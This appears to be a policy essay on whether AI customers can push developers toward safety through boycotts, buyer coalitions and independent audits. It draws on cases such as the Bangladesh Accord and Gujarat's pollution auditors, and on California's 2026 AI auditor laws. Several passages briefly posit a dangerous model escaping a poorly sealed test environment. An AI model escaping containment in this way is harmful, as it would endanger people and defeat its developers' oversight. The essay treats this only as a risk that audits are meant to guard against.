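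Individuals who pay for a chatbot themselves can leave fairly easily. Vincent notes that users' data is mostly text and easy to export, and that many tools work with models from several companies. Developers may try to keep customers with features such as stored memories, but a capable AI system can help move those too. Still, getting enough people to act together is hard, as one would expect from the Bremmer survey.

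### Moving the money to a rival

Easy switching makes people more willing to join a boycott, but it may not make AI any safer. If 100,000 people paying $20 a month move from one developer to another, then at a 50% margin the first loses $12 million a year in profit and the second gains it. But if both developers test new models in poorly sealed environments, an escaped model is still just as likely to harm strangers.

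A boycott improves safety only if the boycotted developer changes its practices to win customers back, or if the one buyers switch to is more careful. Organisers can help by naming acceptable alternatives and making the same demand of them.

Boycotting every developer, as Gary Marcus proposes, would stop buyers from moving their spending from one to another, but they would have to give up AI altogether. Organisers can make a boycott easier to join by targeting fewer developers, but buyers can then switch to the others.

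### Chinese developers and open-weight models

Critics of boycotts can argue that if American developers lost customers, or slowed down to keep them, Chinese companies and open-weight models would fill the gap. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's service, are especially hard to target because they require no subscription and their developers can't recall copies already downloaded. Cecile (2026), in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, shares campaigners' alarm about AI but thinks that people cannot boycott it out of existence.

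The objection is much stronger against some demands than others. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, a $5 million safety report would cost 0.05% of revenue. The report wouldn't change the product, so customers would have no reason to look abroad. But if the developer delayed its next model by a year, a foreign competitor might overtake it and attract the customers who wanted the best model.

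One reply is that governments should agree on limits. The organisers of the proposed Washington march want an international treaty because, they argue, a ban in one country would let development continue elsewhere. They say there are precedents, since humanity has held back from building super-large nuclear warheads and some of the most dangerous biological weapons. One reader of *Conditional Kickstarter* objected that the United States could considerably reduce the danger on its own by slowing development for a few months to a year at the right moment. Buyers can't make a treaty and can only add to the pressure on governments to do so.

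Campaigners could also aim a costly demand at the whole industry. Each developer might promise to delay its most dangerous work if its main competitors did the same, so that none would have to fall behind alone. This would be an assurance contract among sellers. It would fail if an important foreign developer stayed out, and competing companies that agree to delay products may violate antitrust law.

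Buyers have more control when they hold every seller to the same standard. A hospital could require the same third-party audit from an American developer and from a firm that hosts a Chinese open-weight model, so neither could win the contract by skipping it. If most hospitals did this, a careless supplier would lose much of the hospital market wherever its model came from. The standard would still not affect people who run a downloaded model on their own computers, including anyone using one to plan an attack.

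### Why a few large buyers have an advantage

Olson thought that small groups could often succeed where large ones failed, because each member gets a larger share of the benefit and has more influence over the result, and the others notice if someone drops out. Anthropic's five largest customers spent an average of about $1.7 billion each in the first nine months of 2026. If the margin on those sales was 50%, a customer of that size could threaten Anthropic with a loss of $8.5 million by moving 1% of its spending, which is more than the $5 million cost of the safety report. It would take more than 83,000 individual subscribers to make an equally serious threat.

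The Elsevier boycott is a rough comparison. Thousands of individual signers won a few concessions, including getting Elsevier to drop its support for a bill that would have restricted open access to research. In 2015 the Association of Universities in the Netherlands started its own boycott and asked journal editors to resign. Soon afterwards, Elsevier agreed with the association to gradually make articles by Dutch researchers free to read. Critics thought the deal was too weak, and a single case can't prove that size made the difference. But Heyman and colleagues concluded that individual researchers may need the support of universities or funders to have a real effect.

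Large buyers of AI also find it hard to coordinate when they compete with each other. A bank that gives up the best model may lose business to a bank that keeps it, so each has a reason to wait for the others. A coalition of buyers such as PACT AI could reduce that risk by having its members set the same condition at the same time, within antitrust limits on joint refusals to buy. If it had only a handful of members, it could also check fairly easily whether each had kept to the condition.

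## When have buyers enforced safety or labour standards on an industry?

Small groups of powerful buyers and insurers have enforced standards on whole industries several times. American fire insurers did so for electrical goods from the 1890s, and since 2013 clothing brands have got factories in Bangladesh to fix more than 120,000 safety hazards. Other private standards, including those for chemical plants and infant formula, had weaker effects. Much of the difference comes from whether outsiders checked a company's conduct and whether the company lost business for breaking the standard.

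### Insurers and card networks

William Henry Merrill, who had inspected electrical systems for Boston's fire insurers, founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894. Electric wiring was new, and insurers had to pay for the fires it caused. Merrill and a staff of two completed 75 tests in the first year, according to the company history *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*. In 1898 UL published its first list of approved electrical products, and the products carried a label so that buyers could recognise them.

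UL wrote and ran the tests, and insurers gave builders a reason to ask for its label. An insurer could charge more for a building with unapproved equipment or refuse to cover it, much as a cyber insurer can with a company whose computers are poorly protected. A manufacturer that skipped the tests therefore risked losing builders' business.

Lawmakers later gave UL's standards more force. In nearly every American state, building codes require smoke alarms certified to a UL standard, according to ULSE, the non-profit that now writes UL's standards. It's harder to say how many fires or deaths UL has prevented. ULSE cites an estimate that having a working smoke alarm cuts the risk of dying in a fire by 51%, but the estimate doesn't compare certified alarms with uncertified ones.

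Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard created a similar standard to reduce fraud, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). First released in 2004, it sets rules for how businesses protect customers' card details. According to Verizon's *The history of PCI compliance*, a shop that wants to take cards has to accept the standard in its contract with a payment processor. Large retailers hire an approved assessor to check them, while many small ones fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. The networks set the fines for violations, according to the PCI Security Standards Council (2012), which publishes the standard.

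Most businesses still don't meet every requirement of PCI DSS, the payment card industry's data security standard. The share in full compliance fell from 55.4% in 2016 to 36.7% in 2018, according to Verizon research reported in Out-Law's *Risks for businesses falling short on PCI DSS compliance*. By 2022 it was 32.4%, according to *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (Park and Hastings, 2025). That paper compares the standard with American health-privacy rules and with European rules on cybersecurity and personal data, and finds that PCI DSS sanctions are orders of magnitude smaller.

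Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report* found that nearly half of the companies that passed a compliance check fell out of compliance within a year. Card networks may also be reluctant to use their strongest penalty, cutting off a retailer, when the retailer is large, because they would lose the fees they earn on its card sales.

Still, full compliance is a strict measure, since a business can fail by missing one rule. Park and Hastings cite earlier research showing that the standard can reduce card fraud, so even partial compliance may prevent a good deal of it.

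### Tomatoes and eggs

Fires cost insurers money and fraud costs the card industry money, so both had a selfish reason to enforce a standard. But supermarkets and restaurants lost nothing when tomato growers mistreated their workers. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organisation in Florida, gave them a reason to act by campaigning against well-known brands, starting with a boycott of Taco Bell that lasted from 2001 to 2005.

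The coalition then used agreements with large food companies to set up the Fair Food Program, which has a code of conduct for farms. The companies promise to buy the produce the program covers only from farms that meet the code, and they pay a premium of about a penny a pound that goes into workers' pay. If a farm breaks the code and doesn't fix the violation, the program suspends it, and it can't sell to any participating buyer until it complies. There were 14 participating buyers, according to the Fair Food Program (2018).

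Suspension can be expensive for a grower. If a farm sells $20 million of tomatoes a year, half of them to participating buyers, a 90-day suspension would put about $2.5 million of sales at risk. The farm can't store ripe tomatoes until the suspension ends.

The Fair Food Standards Council checks the farms. Its *2024 State of the Program Report* (2025) says that the council regularly publishes data on growers' compliance and workers' complaints. By 2017 the program had suspended seven growers, according to FreshFruitPortal's *U.S.: Fair Food Program releases 2017 annual report*. Four asked to return, and all four met the conditions. No suspension had lasted longer than one 90-day period. In nearly every area of the code, growers' average scores were the highest since the program began. These figures come from the program itself and don't compare its farms with similar farms outside it, but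 they show that it suspended growers and that some returned.

Animal welfare campaigners have had to rely more on publicity. They persuaded food companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a certain date. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of campaign groups, publishes a count of which companies have kept their promises. Sarfas's *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* reports that companies had fulfilled 92% of the commitments due by 2024, up from 89% a year earlier. The count covered 1,147 companies, according to Ethical Marketing News' *New Report*.

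A reader of *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments* (2025) pointed out that even if a high share of companies keep their cage-free commitments, they may not account for an equally high share of eggs. For example, 92 small companies might buy a million eggs each and keep their promises, while eight large ones buy 50 million each and don't. The fulfilment rate would be 92%, but the companies that kept their promises would buy only 19% of the eggs.

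Laws also contributed to the shift to cage-free housing. In August 2025, 45.7% of American laying hens lived in cage-free housing, according to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*. Ten states had banned battery cages or restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens, so Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* warns against crediting campaigners with all of the companies' new commitments. A company selling eggs in those states would have had to change some of its purchases anyway.

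### The audits at Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed 1,134 people, most of whom made clothes for export. According to Doorey's *Lost in Translation* (2025), the managers of one factory, New Wave, had ordered employees back to work despite public warnings that the building was unsafe. The owner had added floors illegally, and the building was not designed to hold heavy machinery.

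At least 29 international brands had bought from the five factories in Rana Plaza, the Bangladeshi building that collapsed in April 2013, and auditors had visited several times. In June 2012 the Indian branch of the German company TÜV Rheinland spent three days auditing Phantom Apparel, on the third floor. *Fig Leaf for Fashion*, a report for the Clean Clothes Campaign (Kelly, Miedema et al., 2019), says the audit report praised the building's "good construction quality" and stated that the factory had the legal approvals it needed. The auditors also missed child labour, although checking for it was part of the audit. TÜV Rheinland later said that such audits don't cover building safety.

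Loblaw, Canada's largest retailer, had more warning, because it had hired Bureau Veritas to audit New Wave against its supplier code. In 2011 and 2012 the auditors reported 30 violations, some of them major, including New Wave's failure to produce a business licence. They also noted that a seventh storey was under construction and included photographs of the illegal floors. Loblaw had chosen a basic audit, though it could have paid for one that covered the building's structure. Doorey writes that Loblaw did nothing about the 30 violations and kept buying from New Wave.

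The courts didn't make Loblaw pay either. Victims and their families sued it and Bureau Veritas for $2 billion, but an Ontario judge dismissed the case in 2017, ruling that Loblaw had no legal duty to protect New Wave's employees and no control over their employer. The judge ordered the plaintiffs to pay the two companies more than C$2.3 million in costs. An appeal court upheld the dismissal, mainly because Bangladeshi law applied and most of the claims were filed too late under it, according to Conflict of Laws' *Ontario Court Holds Law of Bangladesh Applies to Rana Plaza Collapse Claim*.

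The Rana Plaza collapse followed a similar failure in Pakistan. In August 2012 the Ali Enterprises factory there received a certificate under SA8000, a widely used labour standard. Three weeks later a fire killed more than 250 people at the factory, many trapped behind barred windows and locked exits. The audit report described one building unit instead of three, and Kelly and colleagues doubt that the auditors ever entered the one that burned. The Clean Clothes Campaign wants binding rules to replace this kind of auditing, so its choice of cases isn't neutral, but the errors it found in these reports are hard to dismiss. Auditors who need repeat business have a reason to be lenient, and researchers have tested this by changing how auditors are paid.

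### The Bangladesh Accord

Three weeks after the collapse, clothing companies and two international trade union federations began signing the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), a contract whose terms addressed nearly everything that had gone wrong with the audits.

The companies had to pay for a chief safety inspector who was independent of them, the unions and the factories. The inspector's team examined each factory, wrote a report within two weeks and published it within six weeks. If the team found that a factory had no fire doors, for example, every signer that bought from it had to require it to install them by a set date. A factory that refused got a warning, and if it still refused, the signers had to stop buying from it.

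If a brand ignored these duties, the unions could complain to a committee with equal numbers of company and union members and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. The committee had 21 days to decide, and either side could then appeal to binding arbitration. A court in the brand's home country could enforce the arbitrators' ruling. In 2016 the unions took two brands to arbitration, and one of them later settled for $2.3 million, most of which went towards factory repairs.

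The Accord also tried to keep buyers from pushing the whole cost onto factories. Signers had to agree prices or other terms that let factories afford the repairs. For the first two years, they also had to keep ordering about as much as before from their main suppliers, where that was commercially viable. If a factory closed for repairs, its employees were to keep their jobs and regular income for up to six months. Brands may have been less generous in practice. Kelly and colleagues cite research by Mark Anner, who studies labour in supply chains, showing that the prices brands paid Bangladeshi suppliers fell by 13% between 2013 and 2018.

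The Bangladesh Accord's first inspections covered 1,106 factories and found hazards in every one, with more than 80,000 problems in total (IndustriALL, *Bangladesh Accord completes inspections in 1,106 factories*). *Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) reports that the Accord had eliminated over 97,000 hazards by 2018, although many repairs were running late.

The International Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2022) shows that nine years after the Rana Plaza collapse, factories had made 92% of the repairs identified at their first inspection, but only 401 of the 1,392 covered factories had finished all of them. Inspectors had yet to approve the fire alarm system in 1,009 factories, and 511 had not completed their structural repairs. The percentage of repairs completed can overstate how safe a factory is, because moving boxes away from an exit and strengthening a column each count as one repair.

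By then the Accord had also barred 204 factories from selling to its signers, about 9% of the factories it had ever inspected or scheduled for inspection. The Accord did carry out its threat to bar factories, but it seldom had to.

The RMG Sustainability Council, a local body governed by brands, unions and manufacturers, has carried out the inspections since 2020. Its *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) covers 1,773 factories and 156,325 hazards. By 30 June 2026, inspectors had confirmed that 81% of the hazards were fixed. The earlier figure of 92% is not directly comparable, because the council changed its method in January 2026 and the newer figure includes 60,413 hazards that inspectors found on later visits.

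The Accord's inspectors could enforce only the rules its signers had agreed on, and the signers had left boilers to the government. In July 2017 a boiler exploded at the Multifabs factory in Dhaka and killed 13 people. The Accord's inspectors had found 102 hazards there in 2014 and were still pressing for repairs. TÜV Rheinland's auditors, whose job included checking the boiler, had recently given the factory a B for health and safety and decided it needed no follow-up visit. The Accord began a trial of boiler inspections in 2018, and by June 2026 inspectors had examined 3,128 boilers.

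### Did it matter that the Accord was legally binding?

Several North American retailers refused to sign the Accord because it gave unions a role and subjected buyers to binding arbitration. In 2013 Walmart, Gap, Target and others instead formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which grew to 29 companies buying from 600 to 700 factories. The trade publication Just Style reported that the Alliance claimed a repair rate of 93% when it ended in 2018.

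This casts some doubt on the view that the Accord succeeded because unions could take brands to arbitration, although the comparison is inconclusive because the two repair rates are self-reported and cover different sets of factories. The Alliance did share the Accord's main penalty. If a factory failed to comply, all 29 members suspended it together, and they suspended 179 factories over five and a half years. Before Rana Plaza, a factory that lost one customer over safety could look for a less strict one, but afterwards it risked losing a large part of its market at once.

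Arbitration may matter more for keeping buyers committed after public attention fades. The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, and 22 of its 29 members joined a successor. The Accord's signers renewed their agreement in 2018 and again in 2021, and its inspections continue.

### What enforcement changed inside the factories

Repair counts don't show what would have happened without the buyers, because Bangladesh's government was also under foreign pressure to improve safety. *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024) provides better evidence from a randomised experiment. After the collapse, Bangladesh required factories with 50 or more workers to have safety committees with equal numbers of workers and managers, but officials did little to enforce the rule. The Alliance decided to enforce it on its own suppliers.

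Boudreau studied 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers and randomly chose 41 to go through the Alliance's programme first. The other 43 went through it only after the study. The Alliance gave committee members two days of training, had each committee write a plan, and monitored the committees closely for six months. Factories that repeatedly failed to send in evidence moved closer to suspension.

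The committees became more active, and compliance with the law rose by 0.22 standard deviations. An index of safety conditions and awareness rose by 0.16 standard deviations, enough to move a factory from the 50th percentile to about the 56th if scores follow a bell curve. In the 62 factories with usable clinic records, the share of workers seeking medical care fell by 15% to 16%. Official injury registers showed slightly more injuries, mostly minor ones, which Boudreau thinks reflects better reporting. Wages, employment and productivity didn't suffer.

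A few months after the programme ended, the factories were still complying better, but the difference in the safety index was no longer statistically significant. Well-managed factories had made most of the progress, while badly managed ones didn't improve and their workers reported lower job satisfaction. A buyer's threat may have little effect on a supplier that doesn't know how to comply.

The experiment measured only what the committee programme added, because factories in both groups were already subject to the Alliance's building inspections and could already lose its members' business. The small effects therefore don't mean that the Alliance as a whole achieved little. The experiment also couldn't measure any effect on deaths, since none occurred in these factories during the study. The Alliance helped pay for the research but had no right to review or block it.

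Stronger evidence that penalties work comes from Gap's suppliers. *Cooperation and punishment in managing social performance* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2025) uses a regression discontinuity design, which here means comparing factories that barely failed an audit with factories that barely passed. The two groups are probably much alike, so if they later behave differently, the likely reason is how the buyer treated them. Suppliers became 22 percentage points more likely to pass later audits when Gap's response included a threatened penalty, while cooperation without a threat made no such difference.

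Pressure on brands can also raise wages. In the 1990s campaigners accused Nike, Adidas and Reebok of using sweatshops in Indonesia. *Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010) compared wage growth at foreign-owned and exporting factories in the targeted regions and industries before and after the campaigns began. It found large increases in real wages and no significant effect on employment, though profits and investment fell and smaller factories became more likely to close.

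An earlier version, *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (Harrison and Scorse 2004), estimated that unskilled workers' real wages rose 50%, but this was the combined effect of the campaigns and a higher legal minimum wage. According to Boudreau, the campaigns led the government to raise that minimum. If so, the pressure on three shoe companies affected workers partly through the law, including workers who had never made shoes for those companies.

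Working conditions in Bangladesh's garment industry improved after the Rana Plaza factory collapse, but women's wages rose only in the short run. *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath) found this by comparing the industry with a weighted mix of other industries. The Accord's inspectors checked fire doors and columns, but nobody checked that brands paid factories enough to cover higher wages.

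### Standards that companies could ignore

The chemical industry wrote its own rules after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In 1989 the industry's American trade association made its programme, Responsible Care, a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, accidents and other risks. But through the 1990s the association didn't require outside checks or expel companies for falling short.

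In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions: The Chemical Industry's Responsible Care Program* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared toxic emissions from members' and non-members' plants. Members were improving more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggest that, without sanctions, dirty companies could join the program for its good name and keep polluting as before. The industry's trade association later required members to get outside certification.

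Responsible Care may have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that it cut the likelihood of an accident at members' plants by 69%. This may be because companies need little enforcement to follow rules that protect themselves. An explosion can wreck a company's own plant and kill its own staff, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours.

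The Forest Stewardship Council, founded in 1993 by environmental groups, timber companies and others, has used independent certifiers to inspect forests from the start. Under pressure from campaigners, retailers such as Home Depot promised to prefer certified wood. But the timber industry set up competing labels with rules that environmental groups considered weaker, so a company that disliked the council's standard could choose another. Many producers also had no customers asking for a certificate, because most tropical timber stays in the country where it grew.

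The effect of forest certification on deforestation has varied. *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2018) found no evidence that certification reduced forest loss in Mexico. *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, 2015) estimated that it cut deforestation in Indonesia by five percentage points between 2000 and 2008.

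The Nestlé boycott helped produce an international standard, but it did not secure reliable compliance. Campaigners launched it in the United States in 1977 because Nestlé was promoting infant formula in poor countries, where many mothers had to mix it with unsafe water. In 1981 the World Health Organization's member states adopted a code against advertising formula to the public or giving mothers free samples. Nestlé agreed in 1984 to follow the code, and the organisers ended the boycott. They started another in 1988, accusing the company of still supplying free formula to hospitals.

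The code is only a recommendation until a country writes it into law. By 2022, 144 of the WHO's 194 member states had adopted at least part of it, but only 32 had laws that closely matched it, according to a status report by the WHO, UNICEF and the International Baby Food Action Network. In 2021, the Access to Nutrition Initiative, which rates food companies, scored Nestlé's compliance with the code at 57%, one of the better scores in the industry. Forty years after the code was adopted, Nestlé had policies it lacked in 1977, but campaigners were still catching companies breaking the rules.

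### The conditions for success

The cases suggest that four conditions help enforcement: a few powerful buyers, a rule that outsiders can check, an automatic penalty for violations, and legal backing. In UL's case, insurers took the role of the buyers.

| Standard | Few powerful buyers | Checkable rule | Automatic penalty | Legal backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriters Laboratories | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Building codes, later |
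| PCI DSS | Yes | Yes | No, networks decide | Contracts |
| Fair Food Program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Contracts |
| Cage-free eggs | Partly | Yes | No | Bans in some states |
| Bangladesh Accord | Yes | Yes | Yes | Contract and arbitration |
| Responsible Care, 1990s | No | Partly | No | No |
| Forest certification | In some markets | Yes | Partly | Varies by country |
| Infant formula code | No | Partly | No | Laws in some countries |

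A checkable rule seems necessary but not sufficient. Loblaw's auditors found 30 violations of a written code, and nothing happened. The penalty seems to matter most. The Gap study is the best evidence for this because it compared similar factories with and without the threat of a penalty. PCI DSS shows that powerful enforcers aren't enough if they rarely use their power. The egg commitments are the main exception, since companies kept most of them without an automatic penalty, but cages are easy to understand and state laws were pushing in the same direction.

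Eight cases are too few to measure precisely how much each condition matters, and people remember the Accord partly because it worked. The successful enforcers also had something at stake. Insurers and card networks were protecting their own money. Clothing brands acted together only after more than 1,100 people had died, even though two other garment buildings had collapsed in Bangladesh in 2005 and 2006.

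AI meets these conditions only in part. Some buyers are very large (five customers supply about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue), but they haven't agreed on a common demand. Outsiders can easily check whether a developer has published a safety framework or hired an auditor, but it is much harder to check whether it keeps an unreleased model contained. No buyer automatically penalizes a developer for breaking its framework. California's SB 53 provides some legal backing, and governments could add more through their own purchasing standards.

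AI buyers also have fewer sellers to choose from. Clothing brands could drop 204 factories in Bangladesh because well over a thousand others were making similar clothes. Only a handful of developers sell the most capable models, and if two of them fail an audit, a bank that wants such a model may keep buying from them.

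## Can a buyer tell whether an AI company meets a standard?

A buyer can't tell from using a chatbot whether its developer follows a safety standard, and sellers' own accounts are often too vague to help. An outside auditor can find out more, but an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. When researchers in India changed how factories' pollution auditors were chosen, paid and checked, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. California passed laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but developers there can still choose and pay their own auditor, or go without one.

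Economists call something a credence good if the buyer can't judge its quality even after using it. A hospital that buys a chatbot soon learns whether it answers quickly and gets drug names right, but the hospital can't learn from those answers how well the developer guards its unreleased models.

A clean record doesn't tell the hospital much either, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose a careless developer has a 1% chance each year of letting a dangerous model escape, and a careful one has a 0.1% chance. The careless developer will get through five years without an escape 95.1% of the time, and the careful one 99.5% of the time. If a buyer first thought a developer was equally likely to be either, then after five clean years the chance that it is the careful one is

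0.995 / (0.995 + 0.951) ≈ 51%

The buyer has learned almost nothing in five years. The careful developer can't charge more for precautions that customers can't see. To reward that developer, buyers need a signal that a careless one can't easily copy.

### What sellers write about themselves

The easiest evidence for a buyer to get is a form that the seller fills in. The GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 American public bodies, has a widely used one called the AI FactSheet. The form's 23 open-ended questions cover topics such as a product's purpose, training data and test results.

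Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers scored the FactSheet answers from 1, for little or no relevant information, to 3, for substantial disclosure.

Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data, and one wrote only that its data had been "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one FactSheets, including some of those 22, gave no performance results, though 18 of the 21 mentioned a way of measuring performance.

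Even the numbers were hard to interpret. One vendor claimed 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". If nine in ten test questions were easy, a product could score 90% and still get every hard question wrong. None of the vendors reported results on a public dataset, which would have let a buyer repeat the test.

The interviews help explain the gaps. Many vendors treated the FactSheet as marketing because the coalition publishes completed ones in a searchable registry. They also worried that competitors would read anything they told a government. Some had built their products on another company's model and couldn't see how that company had trained it. A city that wants to know about a frontier developer's safety practices may therefore be asking a vendor that doesn't know about them.

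Kuehnert and colleagues measured how much the vendors disclosed, but did not check whether the disclosures were true. They consider the FactSheet useful for starting a conversation, but recommend that the coalition not certify products based on FactSheets alone. They expect buyers will also need independent audits, trials and tests of their own.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

An audit can be as uninformative as a form, and some of the audits at Rana Plaza were. The best evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential have had to get a yearly audit since 1996. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the factory's air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator.

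Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit. Doing the work properly at a textile factory, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly chose 233 factories for the new system in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 continued as before.

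Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory a random auditor that it couldn't replace. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of the work and leave a small profit. Independent engineers then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

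Checking a fifth of the readings is enough to make cheating risky. If an auditor invents ten readings and the engineers have a separate 20% chance of making a repeat visit for each, they have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of checking at least one.

The engineers also visited some factories under the old system. Auditors there reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors put 73% of the factories just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

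The new system cut that share to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the factories under the new one, so the improvement came from the auditors' incentives and not just from hiring more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less than the other factories, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above those limits. The estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers limited the influence of a few extremely dirty factories under the old system.

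The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution rose sharply under the new system when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped. But Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Auditors assigned at random can't afford to do the work if they are paid too little. And if factories still choose their auditors, auditors can win business by being known as lenient, even when engineers check their readings.

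### Could AI customers do the same?

Large AI customers could copy much of this arrangement. If 50 companies each paid $100,000 into a fund, they could use it to hire a qualified auditor, chosen at random, to examine a developer, and a second auditor to repeat a fifth of the first one's tests. The developer would have to give both auditors access, and other customers could free ride by reading the report.

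Deciding what the auditors should measure would be harder. Gujarat's limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and competent engineers could expect to get similar readings. Some rules in developers' safety frameworks are almost as clear, such as a promise to run a certain test before release. Others require auditors to judge something, such as whether a safeguard is adequate, and they could honestly disagree.

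Accurate reports also work only if bad ones have consequences. Gujarat's regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the factories at least once in the year before the experiment, so a factory had good reason to fear an honest auditor. AI companies' customers would have to be willing to stop buying after a bad report.

### How familiarity and payment affect auditors

Auditors of labour conditions also report fewer problems when the company they inspect pays for the audit. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. One large auditing firm did all the audits to check whether the suppliers followed their customers' codes of conduct.

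The average audit found 6.5 violations. Auditors reported 8% fewer when the supplier or its agent paid than when the buyer did, and 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the same supplier before. Returning auditors may look for the same problems as last time, or become too friendly with the managers. Better-trained teams and teams that included women found more violations. Auditors found slightly more violations on surprise visits than on announced ones, but the difference could have been due to chance.

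These effects are much smaller than those in Gujarat, but the studies measured different things. Short and colleagues had no engineers to repeat the inspections, so they couldn't tell how many violations the auditors had missed. They also didn't randomly assign who paid for each audit. But they compared audits of the same supplier and adjusted for the number of earlier audits, so the results don't simply reflect differences between good and bad factories.

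Familiarity between auditors and the companies they audit may be harder to avoid in AI, because few organisations have the skills to examine the most advanced models. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates these models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR wants the companies to keep working with it, and they might not invite back an auditor that criticises them too harshly.

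### Who may audit AI in California

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws that made California the first American state to regulate who may audit AI systems. AB 1405 sets up a public registry of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell a covered AI audit without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law.

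The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary status, "independent verification organisation", for auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the company being audited can't control these auditors. It may pay them market rates, but the payment can't depend on what they find.

Registered auditors can't negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. They also can't review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who in the past 12 months had significant responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit, as Mondaq explains. For example, an engineer who ran a developer's test environments until June couldn't audit them in December. The auditor's report must describe the limits of the audit and state whether the company followed its own safety standards.

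These rules deal with the most obvious conflicts of interest, but they leave out the changes that the researchers made in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's experiment | California's 2026 laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The factory | Researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays? | The factory | A central fund | Usually the developer |
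| Does someone repeat the auditor's checks? | Rarely, if ever | Yes, 20% of them | Not routinely |
| Does accuracy raise the auditor's pay? | No | Yes, in the second year | No |

Gujarat's old system also had safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. They still often misreported. California may enforce its rules better, since anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct and the state can remove the auditor from the registry. But a developer that dislikes an honest report can still hire a different auditor next time.

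Audits are voluntary under SB 813, but the bill gives developers one reason to get them. If someone sues a developer over harm its AI caused, a court can consider an audit, though the audit doesn't settle the case. Customers could give developers a stronger reason by refusing to buy from those that haven't been audited.

Customers would have to check what kind of audit they were getting. An audit against a private standard such as AIUC-1 may not count as a covered audit under AB 1405, because it doesn't necessarily check compliance with state law. If so, the auditor might not have to register or follow the independence rules. AB 1405 requires auditors to give their report to the audited company, so a customer who wants to read it should make access a condition of the sale.

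Executive Order N-9-26, which Newsom signed on 18 September, brought some of the dates forward. California now has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for independent verification organisations, eight months earlier than SB 813 requires. It has until 1 December 2027 to open the registry, 13 months earlier than AB 1405 requires. The new registry deadline is still almost a year after the date by which the White House Accord's signers have promised to hire their auditors.

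### The recommendations of November 2026

The order also called for advice by 16 November on whether the state should go further, including by stationing auditors inside developers' laboratories and requiring a "kill switch", a way to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November.

The papers propose compulsory audits, with the state setting the basic standards and licensing the auditors. They also suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to developers, so that companies no longer hire their own. That would bring California much closer to the Gujarat experiment, although the state would still have to make sure that auditors earned enough to do thorough work and that someone checked their work.

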